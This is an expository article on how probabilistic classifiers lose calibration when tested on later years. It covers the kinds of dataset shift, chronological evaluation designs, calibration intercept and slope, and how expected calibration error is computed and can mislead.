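# Calibration of classifiers tested on later years, measured by expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood

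## Probabilistic classifiers and the test on later years

A probabilistic classifier is a model that gives each possible class a probability instead of only naming one class. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and banks use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them happen. A model can be well calibrated on the years its training data came from but not on later years, because patients, borrowers and the conditions around them change. Temporal dataset shift is the resulting difference between the data from the training years and the data from the later years in which people use the model. Measuring the loss of calibration requires a test on later years, and several common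 ways of running that test underestimate the loss.

### From an input to a probability

Most classifiers compute raw scores first and then convert them to probabilities. A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a borrower's income and debts, and computes one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so the softmax function then converts them to probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into frogs, cats and humans computes logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two outcomes, one logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the event is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The logit is then the log-odds of the event. For example, a probability of 10% means odds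 of 1 to 9, which gives a logit of $\ln(1/9)$, about −2.2.

The softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Whether they match the world has to be checked against data, and no single case can settle it. A prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that ten such predictions are still perfectly calibrated if seven come true. Weather forecasters made this kind of comparison long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

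For a binary classifier $f$ the exact condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens. In words: among the cases that receive the probability $s$, a share $s$ have the event.

With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways. *Confidence calibration* requires only that the top class's probability match how often that class is correct. *Classwise calibration* applies the binary condition to each class separately. The strictest form, *multiclass calibration*, requires that among cases with the same full list of probabilities, all the classes occur in the stated proportions. If a network gives each of ten pictures 0.6 for frog, 0.4 for cat and 0 for human, and six are frogs and four are humans, its top class is right 60% of the time, so it has confidence calibration on these pictures. It fails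 classwise calibration because cats had a probability of 40% but never appeared, while humans had 0% but appeared four times.

An error in the probabilities for cats and humans might be acceptable in a program that only labels photographs, but it might not be in a car. The German organisation appliedAI, in its overview of calibration, gives the example of a car that must decide whether to swerve. Even if "frog" is the most likely label at 60%, a 40% chance that the object ahead is a human calls for different behaviour than a 40% chance that it is a cat.

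Silva Filho and colleagues criticize later work for often overlooking how weak confidence calibration is. Even so, classwise calibration does not guarantee it. They construct 40 cases in which the probabilities are calibrated for every class, yet only 7 of the 20 predictions with a top probability of 0.4 are correct, instead of the expected 8. This can happen because the classwise check pools every case that gives a class 0.4, including those in which another class has 0.6. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that all of these forms of calibration reduce to the binary condition once the event is specified, such as "the top class is correct" or "the picture shows a cat". A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event it concerns.

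### Accuracy, ranking and the decisions that need more

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's top class is correct. It is largely independent of calibration, as two extreme examples from appliedAI show. A classifier that is always right, but gives its top class a probability barely above the others, has perfect accuracy and very poor calibration. Calibration is perfect, however, for a classifier that gives every case the overall class frequencies, even though it cannot tell cases apart.

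Ranking is another property, usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by errors in their scale. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear not to need advanced surgery.

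Some uses need only the ranking of the scores. A tax office with the staff for 500 audits can take the 500 highest scores, whatever their scale. Treatment decisions usually rely on a threshold, so the scale matters. If the harms of the two possible errors are known, the best threshold is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, since 1/(1+9) is 10%. Outside specialist hospitals, the same probability can guide referral to an oncology centre. The 10% threshold no longer reflects this weighting of harms if the true risk at a predicted 10% is 3% or 25%.

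*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation of two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUC would therefore have meant using the model that leads to overtreatment. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, calibration is the measure that medical machine-learning studies most often leave out.

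Loan pricing depends directly on correct probabilities. According to a note from the Bank for International Settlements, banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them partly through the price of the loan. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 and loses 40% of it when a borrower defaults. At a default probability of 5%, the expected loss is 200. If the true probability is 8%, the expected loss is 320, and the bank has underpriced every such loan by 120, however well it ranks its customers. Referral to a human also depends on correct probabilities. A system that refers every case with a top probability below 0.8 will refer too few if its probabilities are too high.

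### The chronological test

The test that matches actual use keeps the order of time. With data from 2010 to 2018 it could run like this:

1. Train the candidate models on 2010 to 2014. Hold back some cases from those same years, to have an in-period score for comparison.
2. Use 2015 to choose among the candidates and to fit any recalibration, meaning a map from a finished model's outputs to better probabilities, without retraining the model.
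3. Change nothing further, and score the probabilities on 2016, 2017 and 2018, one year at a time.

Most scoring uses two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

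In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern with measurements from 15 laboratory assays used in drug discovery. They split each assay's history into five folds by date, trained models on the first one, two or three folds, selected and calibrated them on the next fold, and tested them on the one after that.

Much published work does something else. It shuffles all the cases and draws a test set at random, so that cases from 2018 sit in both the training set and the test set. The model has then already seen the conditions of every year on which it faces a test. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a ship's engine data, describes the effect as interpolation: nearly every test record has neighbours in time among the training records. When that study switched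 to a chronological split, the ranking of its two families of models reversed. (It predicted a quantity, not a class, but the mechanism is the same.)

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of calibration under random and time-ordered splits, using ten days of advertising clicks. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.0051 under a random split and 0.0092 when trained on five days and tested on the next. The ratio was similar when Liu repeated the training with other random seeds, but it varied widely for two neural networks, and in one run the random split gave the higher ECE. When Liu moved the training window forward by a day, the difference in AUC between the two splits almost vanished, but logistic regression's ECE under the random split was still only about half its ECE under the time-ordered split. A random split can therefore hide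 a loss of calibration even when it measures ranking accurately. This evidence comes from one data set and covers days rather than years.

A random split overstates a model's performance more when the data change over time. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that random splitting raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 in 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, and by close to nothing in data without real drift.

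### One cutoff or many

In a fixed-cutoff design, researchers train a model once and test it on later years without updating it. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an early standard benchmark for temporal shift, uses this as its main design. One of its tasks is to classify American yearbook portraits by gender, with training photographs from before 1970 and test photographs from after. Performance across the benchmark fell by 20% on average from the training period to the later one, and *Drift Happens* (2026) has since reproduced the decline on the portraits. The 20% does not estimate a typical model's loss, because Yao and colleagues included only data sets with a substantial drop. They also measured accuracy and AUC, not calibration.

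A single cutoff also makes it hard to separate the effect of the model's age from the peculiarities of the test year. If a model does badly in its third year, the cause may be its age or a recession. Rolling designs address this by moving the cutoff forward and repeating the test. In Liu's study, 28 October was the third test day for one set of models and the second for another, so the same day was tested at two distances from the cutoff. Rolling evaluation is also closer to practice where an organisation updates its models. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, scored 1.35 million loans in yearly windows from 2010 to 2018. They compared a frozen model with one recalibrated every year on the previous year's labels and one retrained every year on the previous three years.

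### Late labels and leaks

The outcome of a case becomes known only some time after the date on the case. If "default" means default within twelve months, then on 1 January 2020 a bank has complete outcomes only for loans from 2018 and earlier. A test that calibrates on all loans from 2019 and then scores those from 2020 uses information the bank would not have had. Rahman and Tabassum compute their measures only after outcomes are in, and let each decision affect only later windows. But that rule is defined by windows, not calendar dates, and a loan from December has hardly had time to default by January, so their yearly recalibration is probably somewhat more up to date than a bank could manage.

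Dropping cases without outcomes also introduces a bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only trials that have ended. If the trials were sorted by start date, the most recent period would contain almost only short ones, because the long ones were still running. The study sorts by completion date instead, which makes the periods more alike.

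The worst leak for calibration is calibrating on labels from the test year. Suppose a frozen model gives an average default probability of 5% in a year when 8% of borrowers default. Shifting its logits until the average is 8% removes that error by construction, so a test on the same year will look excellent, even though nobody knew the 8% when the bank set its prices. The adjustment is still legitimate as a diagnosis. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) applies the target period's observed default rate in this way and calls the method "oracle-style". Liu also fits such oracles, but keeps them separate from the usable version, which learns only from the hours before the test period.

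Choosing a model by its score on the test years is a subtler form of the same problem. In Roth's experiments, picking the best of several configurations by test performance inflated the AUC by 0.040 on average, mostly because the data sets were small. Roth also found that fitting a calibrator on all the data caused almost no inflation, but this is little reassurance here, because recalibration normally preserves the order of the scores and so barely changes the AUC, whatever it does to the probabilities.

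### What can change between the years

A chronological test registers the total effect of whatever changed, and researchers distinguish three kinds of change because each damages probabilities differently.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes while the outcome's probability for a given input stays the same.
- **Label shift:** the frequency of the classes changes while the inputs typical of each class stay the same.
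- **Concept shift:** the outcome's probability for a given input changes.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, train a model on artificial data sets that contain all three and combinations of them. Rahman and Tabassum likewise assume no particular mechanism for their loans, because the three may occur together and a worse score in 2016 is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

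## How calibration is lost when the data change

A frozen model, which is not updated after training, gives the same input the same probability every year, but calibration compares its probabilities with the frequencies observed in the later year. The kind of shift determines how much the two differ and whether a single adjustment can correct the difference.

### Label shift

Label shift is typical of problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). A disease causes symptoms, for example, and an epidemic can make the disease more common without changing the symptoms of the people who have it. Bayes' rule separates the two parts:

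$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how typical the input $x$ is of cases with the event, compared with cases without it. Label shift changes only the second factor, the class odds. The correct new odds for $x$ are therefore the old odds for $x$ times the ratio of new to old class odds.

Suppose the event falls from 20% to 10% of cases. The class odds fall from 0.25 to 0.111, a ratio of 0.444. A case with a score of 0.50 had odds of 1 and should now have odds of 0.444, which is a probability of 0.31. In log-odds the change is ln 0.444, or −0.81, for every case. In probabilities it is uneven: 0.90 becomes 0.80, 0.60 becomes 0.40, and 0.10 becomes 0.047. The frozen model is furthest off in the middle of the scale, but at the low end it overstates the risk by a factor of about two. (With more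 than two classes, one multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new to its old frequency, then rescales them all to add up to one.)

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) traces the formula's use in logistic regression back to at least 1979. The formula is popular in credit risk because the probabilities it produces always stay below 1. Multiplying the probabilities directly can give values above 1, since doubling 0.6 gives 1.2. The formula requires the new class frequency, which an organisation may have to estimate before any outcomes are known.

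When events become rarer, fewer inputs resemble those of cases with the event, so a frozen model's average prediction falls, but by too little. Suppose the model's predictions average 0.50 for cases with the event and 0.125 for the others. If 20% of cases have the event, the overall average is 0.20, which matches the true rate. If only 10% do, the average is 0.1625, well above the true rate of 0.10.

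A better model of the training data would not have prevented this loss of calibration. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulates a classifier that gives the true probability for every input in the training data, and even that classifier needs the correction once the class frequencies change. The correction does not require such an accurate model, though. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives it for scores instead of inputs, which works because the scores within each class keep their distribution, as the inputs do. If a model was calibrated only on average, with errors that cancelled among cases with the same score, the correction makes it calibrated on average again. If a model's log-odds were already wrong by some amount, they remain wrong by the same amount after the correction.

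### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the true probability for each input does not change. A model that computes exactly that probability stays calibrated however the mix of inputs changes, so Tasche calls this shift "rather benign in principle". Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, call calibration brittle and easily lost under minimal covariate shifts. Both positions can hold, because a model can be calibrated on the original data without computing the true probability for each input.

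Suppose that half of the cases with a score of 0.3 belong to a group whose true event rate is 0.1, and the other half to a group whose true rate is 0.5. The event occurs in 30% of these cases overall, so the model is calibrated at this score. Later, the first group makes up 80% of these cases and the second 20%. Neither group's rate has changed, but the overall rate is now 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.18, while the model still gives 0.3.

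Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish moderate from strong calibration. *Moderate calibration* requires the predicted rate to match the observed rate among cases with the same score. *Strong calibration* requires this match for every combination of inputs. In one of their simulations, two of a model's coefficients are too high and two too low. The errors cancel, so the calibration curve is perfect on ten million patients even though the rates for individual input patterns scatter around it. They consider strong calibration utopian. Even with only four predictors and the correct type of model, 10,000 patients were too few to get every pattern right, and the results became nearly perfect only with ten million. Almost any real model is therefore vulnerable to covariate shift to some degree. How much its calibration suffers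 depends on whether the model is wrong about the groups whose shares change. For example, a rise in the share of older patients does no harm if the model is right about both the old and the young.

Pampari and Ermon trained a small neural network on simulated data in which the true probability depended on one coordinate. They then recalibrated it on more data from the same source with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to frequencies. Of the source cases with predicted probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive. When the inputs came from a different distribution, nearly all the cases in that band were positive. The recalibrated model could even do worse than the original on those inputs, because the step function had been fitted to the source distribution.

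The average calibration error can also change without any single prediction getting better or worse. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) sets up a true probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and a model that gives $1/(1+e^{-5x})$, which is much too steep. At $x=0$ both equal 0.5, so the error is zero. At $x=0.5$ the model gives 0.92 and the true probability is 0.62. If inputs cluster around $x=0$ one year and around $x=0.5$ the next, the average calibration error rises, even though the model's error at each $x$ is the same in both years.

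### Inputs far from the training data

Neural networks often give one class a very high probability even when a new input resembles nothing in the training years. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this almost always happens far from the data in classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes the logits in each with a linear formula. A straight line away from the data eventually enters a region that extends without limit, where the logits change at a constant rate with distance. If the gap between two classes' logits is 0.5 times the distance, the softmax gives the leading class 0.73 at a distance of 2 and 0.993 at a distance of 10. The second figure comes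 from extending the linear formula and has no support from training cases.

This may not be the main reason for overconfidence in practice. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph cannot move arbitrarily far away. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who consider overlap in the network's last layer more important. Networks map many different inputs to similar internal features, so an unfamiliar input can have nearly the same features as familiar ones and get similar confidence. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) fills half of each training batch with artificial inputs and penalizes the network when it does not give all classes equal probability on them. Most year-to-year changes are probably milder, but a new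 loan product or a new virus can produce inputs this unfamiliar.

### Concept shift

Concept shift changes the true probability for a given input, so even a model that was right about every input becomes wrong. The change is easy to correct when it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If better surgery multiplies every patient's odds of dying by 0.444, subtracting 0.81 from each predicted log-odds fully corrects the model, just as under label shift.

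The change usually differs between patients. For example, suppose two groups of equal size both have a score of 0.30 and a true risk of 0.30. A new drug then halves the risk in the first group to 0.15 and does nothing for the second. Recalibration that uses only the score must give both groups the same number. The best choice is 0.225, which matches the pooled rate but is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The model is calibrated again in the usual sense, but it now gives the same score to groups with different risks, as in the mixed-group example, so it will lose calibration when the mix next changes.

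The scores can also rank cases in the wrong order. If the first group had started with a score of 0.34, its risk would now be 0.17, below the other group's 0.30, but its score would still be the higher of the two. A recalibration map that preserves order cannot correct this. Tasche calls the assumption that the new probability is a function of the old one "rather strong", because it requires the old probability to contain everything the inputs can reveal about the outcome in the new data. When this assumption fails, correcting the probabilities requires the inputs themselves.

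### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers summarize the commonest errors. Let $L$ be the model's log-odds for a case. A logistic regression of the new outcomes on $L$ fits

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=a+b\,L.$$

The *calibration slope* is $b$, ideally 1. The *calibration intercept* is the value of $a$ from a second fit that holds $b$ at 1, and is ideally 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one that it underestimates risk. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too close together. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and $a=0$, a predicted probability of 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of 0.75, and 0.10 corresponds to 0.25.

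In theory, label shift gives a previously calibrated model an intercept equal to the log of the ratio of new to old class odds and leaves the slope at 1. Covariate shift leaves the intercept at 0 and the slope at 1 if the model predicts the true probabilities. Otherwise, both can take almost any value. In the steep-model example, the slope is 0.2 wherever the inputs lie, but the intercept is negative when they cluster around 0.5 and positive when they cluster around −0.5. Concept shift moves the intercept if all the odds change by the same factor, and lowers the slope if the predictors lose some of their predictive power.

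Published validations offer a rough test of reasoning backwards from these numbers. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) develops a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, on 1,295 patients and applies it to three other samples. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) report a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was taken from 18 European and American centres to Innsbruck. These cases compare places instead of years, but the arithmetic is the same. The third column is the log of the class-odds ratio, calculated from the event rates.

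| Validation | Event rate, old → new | Intercept if pure label shift | Measured intercept | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis, sample 1 (Debray and colleagues) | 22% → 16% | −0.39 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Thrombosis, sample 2 (Debray and colleagues) | 22% → 13% | −0.64 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Thrombosis, sample 3 (Debray and colleagues) | 22% → 23% | +0.06 | +0.64 | 1.12 |
| Coronary disease (Van Calster and colleagues) | 31% → 44% | +0.56 | −1.04 | 0.63 |

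Only the first row fits label shift, but it could also reflect a lower risk for the same kind of patient, since the patients' predictors looked almost the same as before. In the second sample the event rate fell by even more, yet the intercept stayed near zero. Only 46% of these patients had an abnormal D-dimer blood test, compared with 69% in the development data. The model's predicted risks therefore fell along with the event rate, as expected under covariate shift when a model is roughly right.

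In the third sample, which came from secondary care, the event rate had hardly changed, but the true odds were about 1.9 times the predicted ones. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors. In Innsbruck, the disease was more common than in the development data, but the model still overestimated the risk. Correcting that model for the higher event rate alone would have made the overestimation worse.

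*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) shows by simulation why it is hard to infer the cause of miscalibration from the calibration slope and intercept. The simulation kept the population and the true risks fixed and changed only how precisely, and on what scale, a predictor was measured. In a model with one predictor, noisier measurement at validation gave median slopes of 0.25 to 0.43, which could easily be mistaken for overfitting. More precise measurement also damaged calibration, giving slopes of 2.16 to 3.16, because the model's coefficient was right for the noisier measurements. When the new measurements were just as precise but higher by a constant, the intercept was −0.15, the slope was 1.00, and the AUC was unchanged at 0.70. Label shift produces the same pattern, but the class frequencies in this simulation had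 not changed.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives a real example of the same pattern in predicting lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In a population with a lower incidence, the model had a calibration slope of 1.13, a calibration intercept of −1.04 and almost the same AUC as in the original population. Label shift is a natural explanation, but data from 100 patients, 25 of whom had the event, can hardly rule out other explanations.

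Changes in the AUC and the inputs can help identify the kind of shift. Tasche shows that pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a clear change in AUC rules it out, but an unchanged AUC does not confirm it, as the simulation shows. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends calculating the AUC that the model would have in the new population if all its probabilities were right. If the measured AUC is clearly lower than this, the relation between predictors and outcome has probably changed, and a more uniform mix of patients is not enough to explain the drop. If everyone's odds fall by the same factor and the mix of inputs stays the same, a frozen model's average prediction does not change, whereas under label shift it falls part of the way to the new outcome rate. But Tasche also describes a wider family, *factorizable joint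 shift*, in which the inputs and the classes change together. The correct odds are again the old odds times a constant, but the constant need not equal the class-odds ratio.

The two numbers therefore indicate the size of a simple repair better than the cause of the miscalibration. They can also both look ideal while the calibration curve is bent, as Van Calster and Nieboer's simulations with a missing nonlinear effect show. Using only one of them is riskier still. If label shift halved the event rate, for example, the slope would stay at 1, yet Stevens and Poppe (2020) found that 17 of the 33 validation papers they reviewed from 2017 and 2018 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

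### Causes that come with time

Populations change because of ageing, new treatments and better prevention, among other reasons (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). Models for heart surgery and kidney injury have come to overestimate risk over the years. European fertility clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which can change the chance of a birth for a couple with the same characteristics. Outside medicine, Helli and colleagues point to changes in policy and equipment.

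When the data follow a trend, a model can be out of date before it is first used. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that a model fitted to a period of steady change is calibrated to the middle of that period. If the event rate rises by one percentage point a year from 10% to 14% over five training years, the model's average prediction is about 12%. If the trend continues, the next year's rate is 15%, so the predictions of a model that ignores the date start about three points too low on average.

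Changes in measurement and coding can look like changes in the patients. This can happen when a laboratory switches to another manufacturer's glucose monitors, or when a hospital starts to count anyone on blood-pressure drugs as having hypertension, whatever their reading. Models can also depend on equipment in unintended ways. Van Calster and Steyerberg's paper describes a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the AUC was 0.52, little better than chance. New scanners could make such a model's predictions less reliable even if the patients stayed the same.

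*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) analyses changes in when and what staff record. If doctors order a blood test only when they are worried, having a result is itself a sign of risk, and a model will use it. Once the test becomes routine, more patients have a result, which changes the inputs, and having one is a weaker sign of risk, which changes the probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs. The recorded data then show both covariate shift and concept shift, although the patients and their outcomes are the same as before. Recorded outcomes can also change, because a clinic that scans its patients more often will find more relapses. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists the intensity of follow-up among the sources of concept shift between medical centres, and follow-up can also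 change over time within one centre.

### Feedback from the model's own use

A model can also lose calibration because people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk above 0.20, and the treatment halves the risk. Patients with a score of 0.30 then have the event 15% of the time, while untreated patients with a score of 0.10 still have it 10% of the time. Across these two groups the calibration slope is only 0.34, and the model appears to overestimate high risks badly. Its probabilities were correct for risk without treatment, but, as Van Calster and Steyerberg stress, nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

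Routine recalibration makes this worse. It would lower the score of 0.30 to 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the next such patients would go untreated and their risk would return to 0.30. Before recalibrating, the hospital has to decide whether the score should estimate the risk under current care or the risk without the treatment that the score triggers. To decide whom to treat, it needs the risk without that treatment.

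Other kinds of feedback affect calibration differently. Luijken and colleagues suggest that once doctors know which predictors a model uses, they may measure them more carefully in patients they suspect of having the disease. In a simulation with more precise measurements for cases with the event, the calibration slope rose to 1.29, the opposite of the effect of successful treatment, and the AUC improved slightly. Helli and colleagues mention fraudsters, who adapt to the model on purpose. If they learn to imitate ordinary customers, fraud becomes more common among transactions with low scores, which nobody checks, and the model underestimates their risk.

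Lenders face a further difficulty because they see outcomes only for the loans they grant. If loan officers reject most applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.30 and accept a few they know to be reliable, fewer than 30% of the accepted borrowers will default, and the model will appear to overestimate risk at that score. Recalibrating on those loans would then assign the same low risk to every applicant with that score, including those the officers had good reason to reject.

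## How expected calibration error is computed and when it misleads

The calibration intercept and slope describe a straight line on the log-odds scale, so they can miss a bend in the calibration curve. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't require the curve to have a particular shape, but its value depends on how the analyst chooses the bins and on the number of test cases, which usually differs from year to year.

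### The calculation

For a model that predicts one event, the steps are:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and divide them into bins.
2. In each bin, compute the mean prediction and the share of cases that had the event.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results.

With $n_b$ of the $n$ cases in bin $b$, mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, this is

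$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\right|.$$

The table gives a worked example with 100 cases in four bins. All cases in a bin have the same prediction, to keep the arithmetic simple. The event counts are roughly what label shift would produce if it halved the odds.

| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Events | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
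| 0 to 0.25 | 50 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.080.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same information, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The four points here are (0.10, 0.06), (0.30, 0.20), (0.70, 0.55) and (0.90, 0.80). A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal, but these all lie below it, so the model overestimates the risk at every level. ECE is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each point. The points alone do not show these weights, so Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, draw their diagram's curve thicker where there are more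 predictions. They suspect ECE has stayed popular despite its known flaws partly because people can read it off such a diagram.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the true calibration error is at least the difference between the average prediction and the event rate, which gives a quick check that doesn't require bins. In the example, the average prediction is 0.34 and the event rate is 0.26. The difference of 0.08 equals the ECE because all four gaps have the same sign.

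### The event's probability or the top class's

With two classes, ECE can use either the probability of the event, as above, or the probability of the more likely class. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes both conventions. Under the second, a predicted event probability of 0.10 becomes a confidence of 0.90 in "no event", and accuracy replaces the observed frequency.

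In the example, 60 cases then have a confidence of 0.90. The model is correct on 47 of the 50 for which it predicts no event and 8 of the 10 for which it predicts one, for an accuracy of 91.7%. The other 40 cases have a confidence of 0.70, and the model is correct on 27 of them, or 67.5%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.017 and 0.025, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.017 + 0.4 × 0.025, or 0.020.

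The same 100 predictions therefore have a binary ECE of 0.080 and a top-class ECE of 0.020. A model that overestimates risk is underconfident when it predicts no event and overconfident when it predicts one, and these errors can offset each other in the top-class ECE. This is a serious drawback in tests on later years, because a change in the event rate tends to push all the errors in predicted risk in the same direction. When the bins mirror each other around 0.5, as they do here, the top-class ECE of a two-class model cannot exceed its binary ECE.

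### Choices that move the number

Using more bins usually raises ECE. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) recalibrated a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 of them using a root-mean-square version of ECE. The error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) warn that analysts can skew the result by their choice of bins, even unintentionally. This is a particular problem when a regulator wants a universal standard.

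The bins can have equal widths, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of cases. Neural networks tend to give their top class a probability close to 1, so most cases fall in the last one or two equal-width bins, and those bins determine nearly the whole score. Rare events cause the same problem at the low end. If 2% of borrowers default, a lender's model may give almost everyone a probability below 0.1, which puts them in the first of ten equal-width bins. Equal-count bins are narrower where predictions are concentrated, so they show calibration there in more detail.

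The result also depends on how the gaps are averaged. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight each bin by its width instead of its number of cases, so their version estimates the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal. In the example, equal weights for the four bins give about 0.098 instead of 0.080, because the large bin with the smallest gap counts for less. Squaring the gaps, averaging them with the usual weights and taking the square root gives 0.091. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer this version because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do the most harm.

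With more than two classes, ECE usually covers only the top class. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, propose *static calibration error*, which computes the binary ECE for each class separately and averages the results over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{SCE}=\frac{\text{ECE}_1+\text{ECE}_2+\dots+\text{ECE}_K}{K},$$

where $\text{ECE}_k$ uses the probabilities given to class $k$ and the frequency with which that class occurs. For the 100 cases above, this gives 0.080 again. With hundreds of classes, however, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero and can wash out the score, so Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out those below a cutoff such as 0.01 or 0.001.

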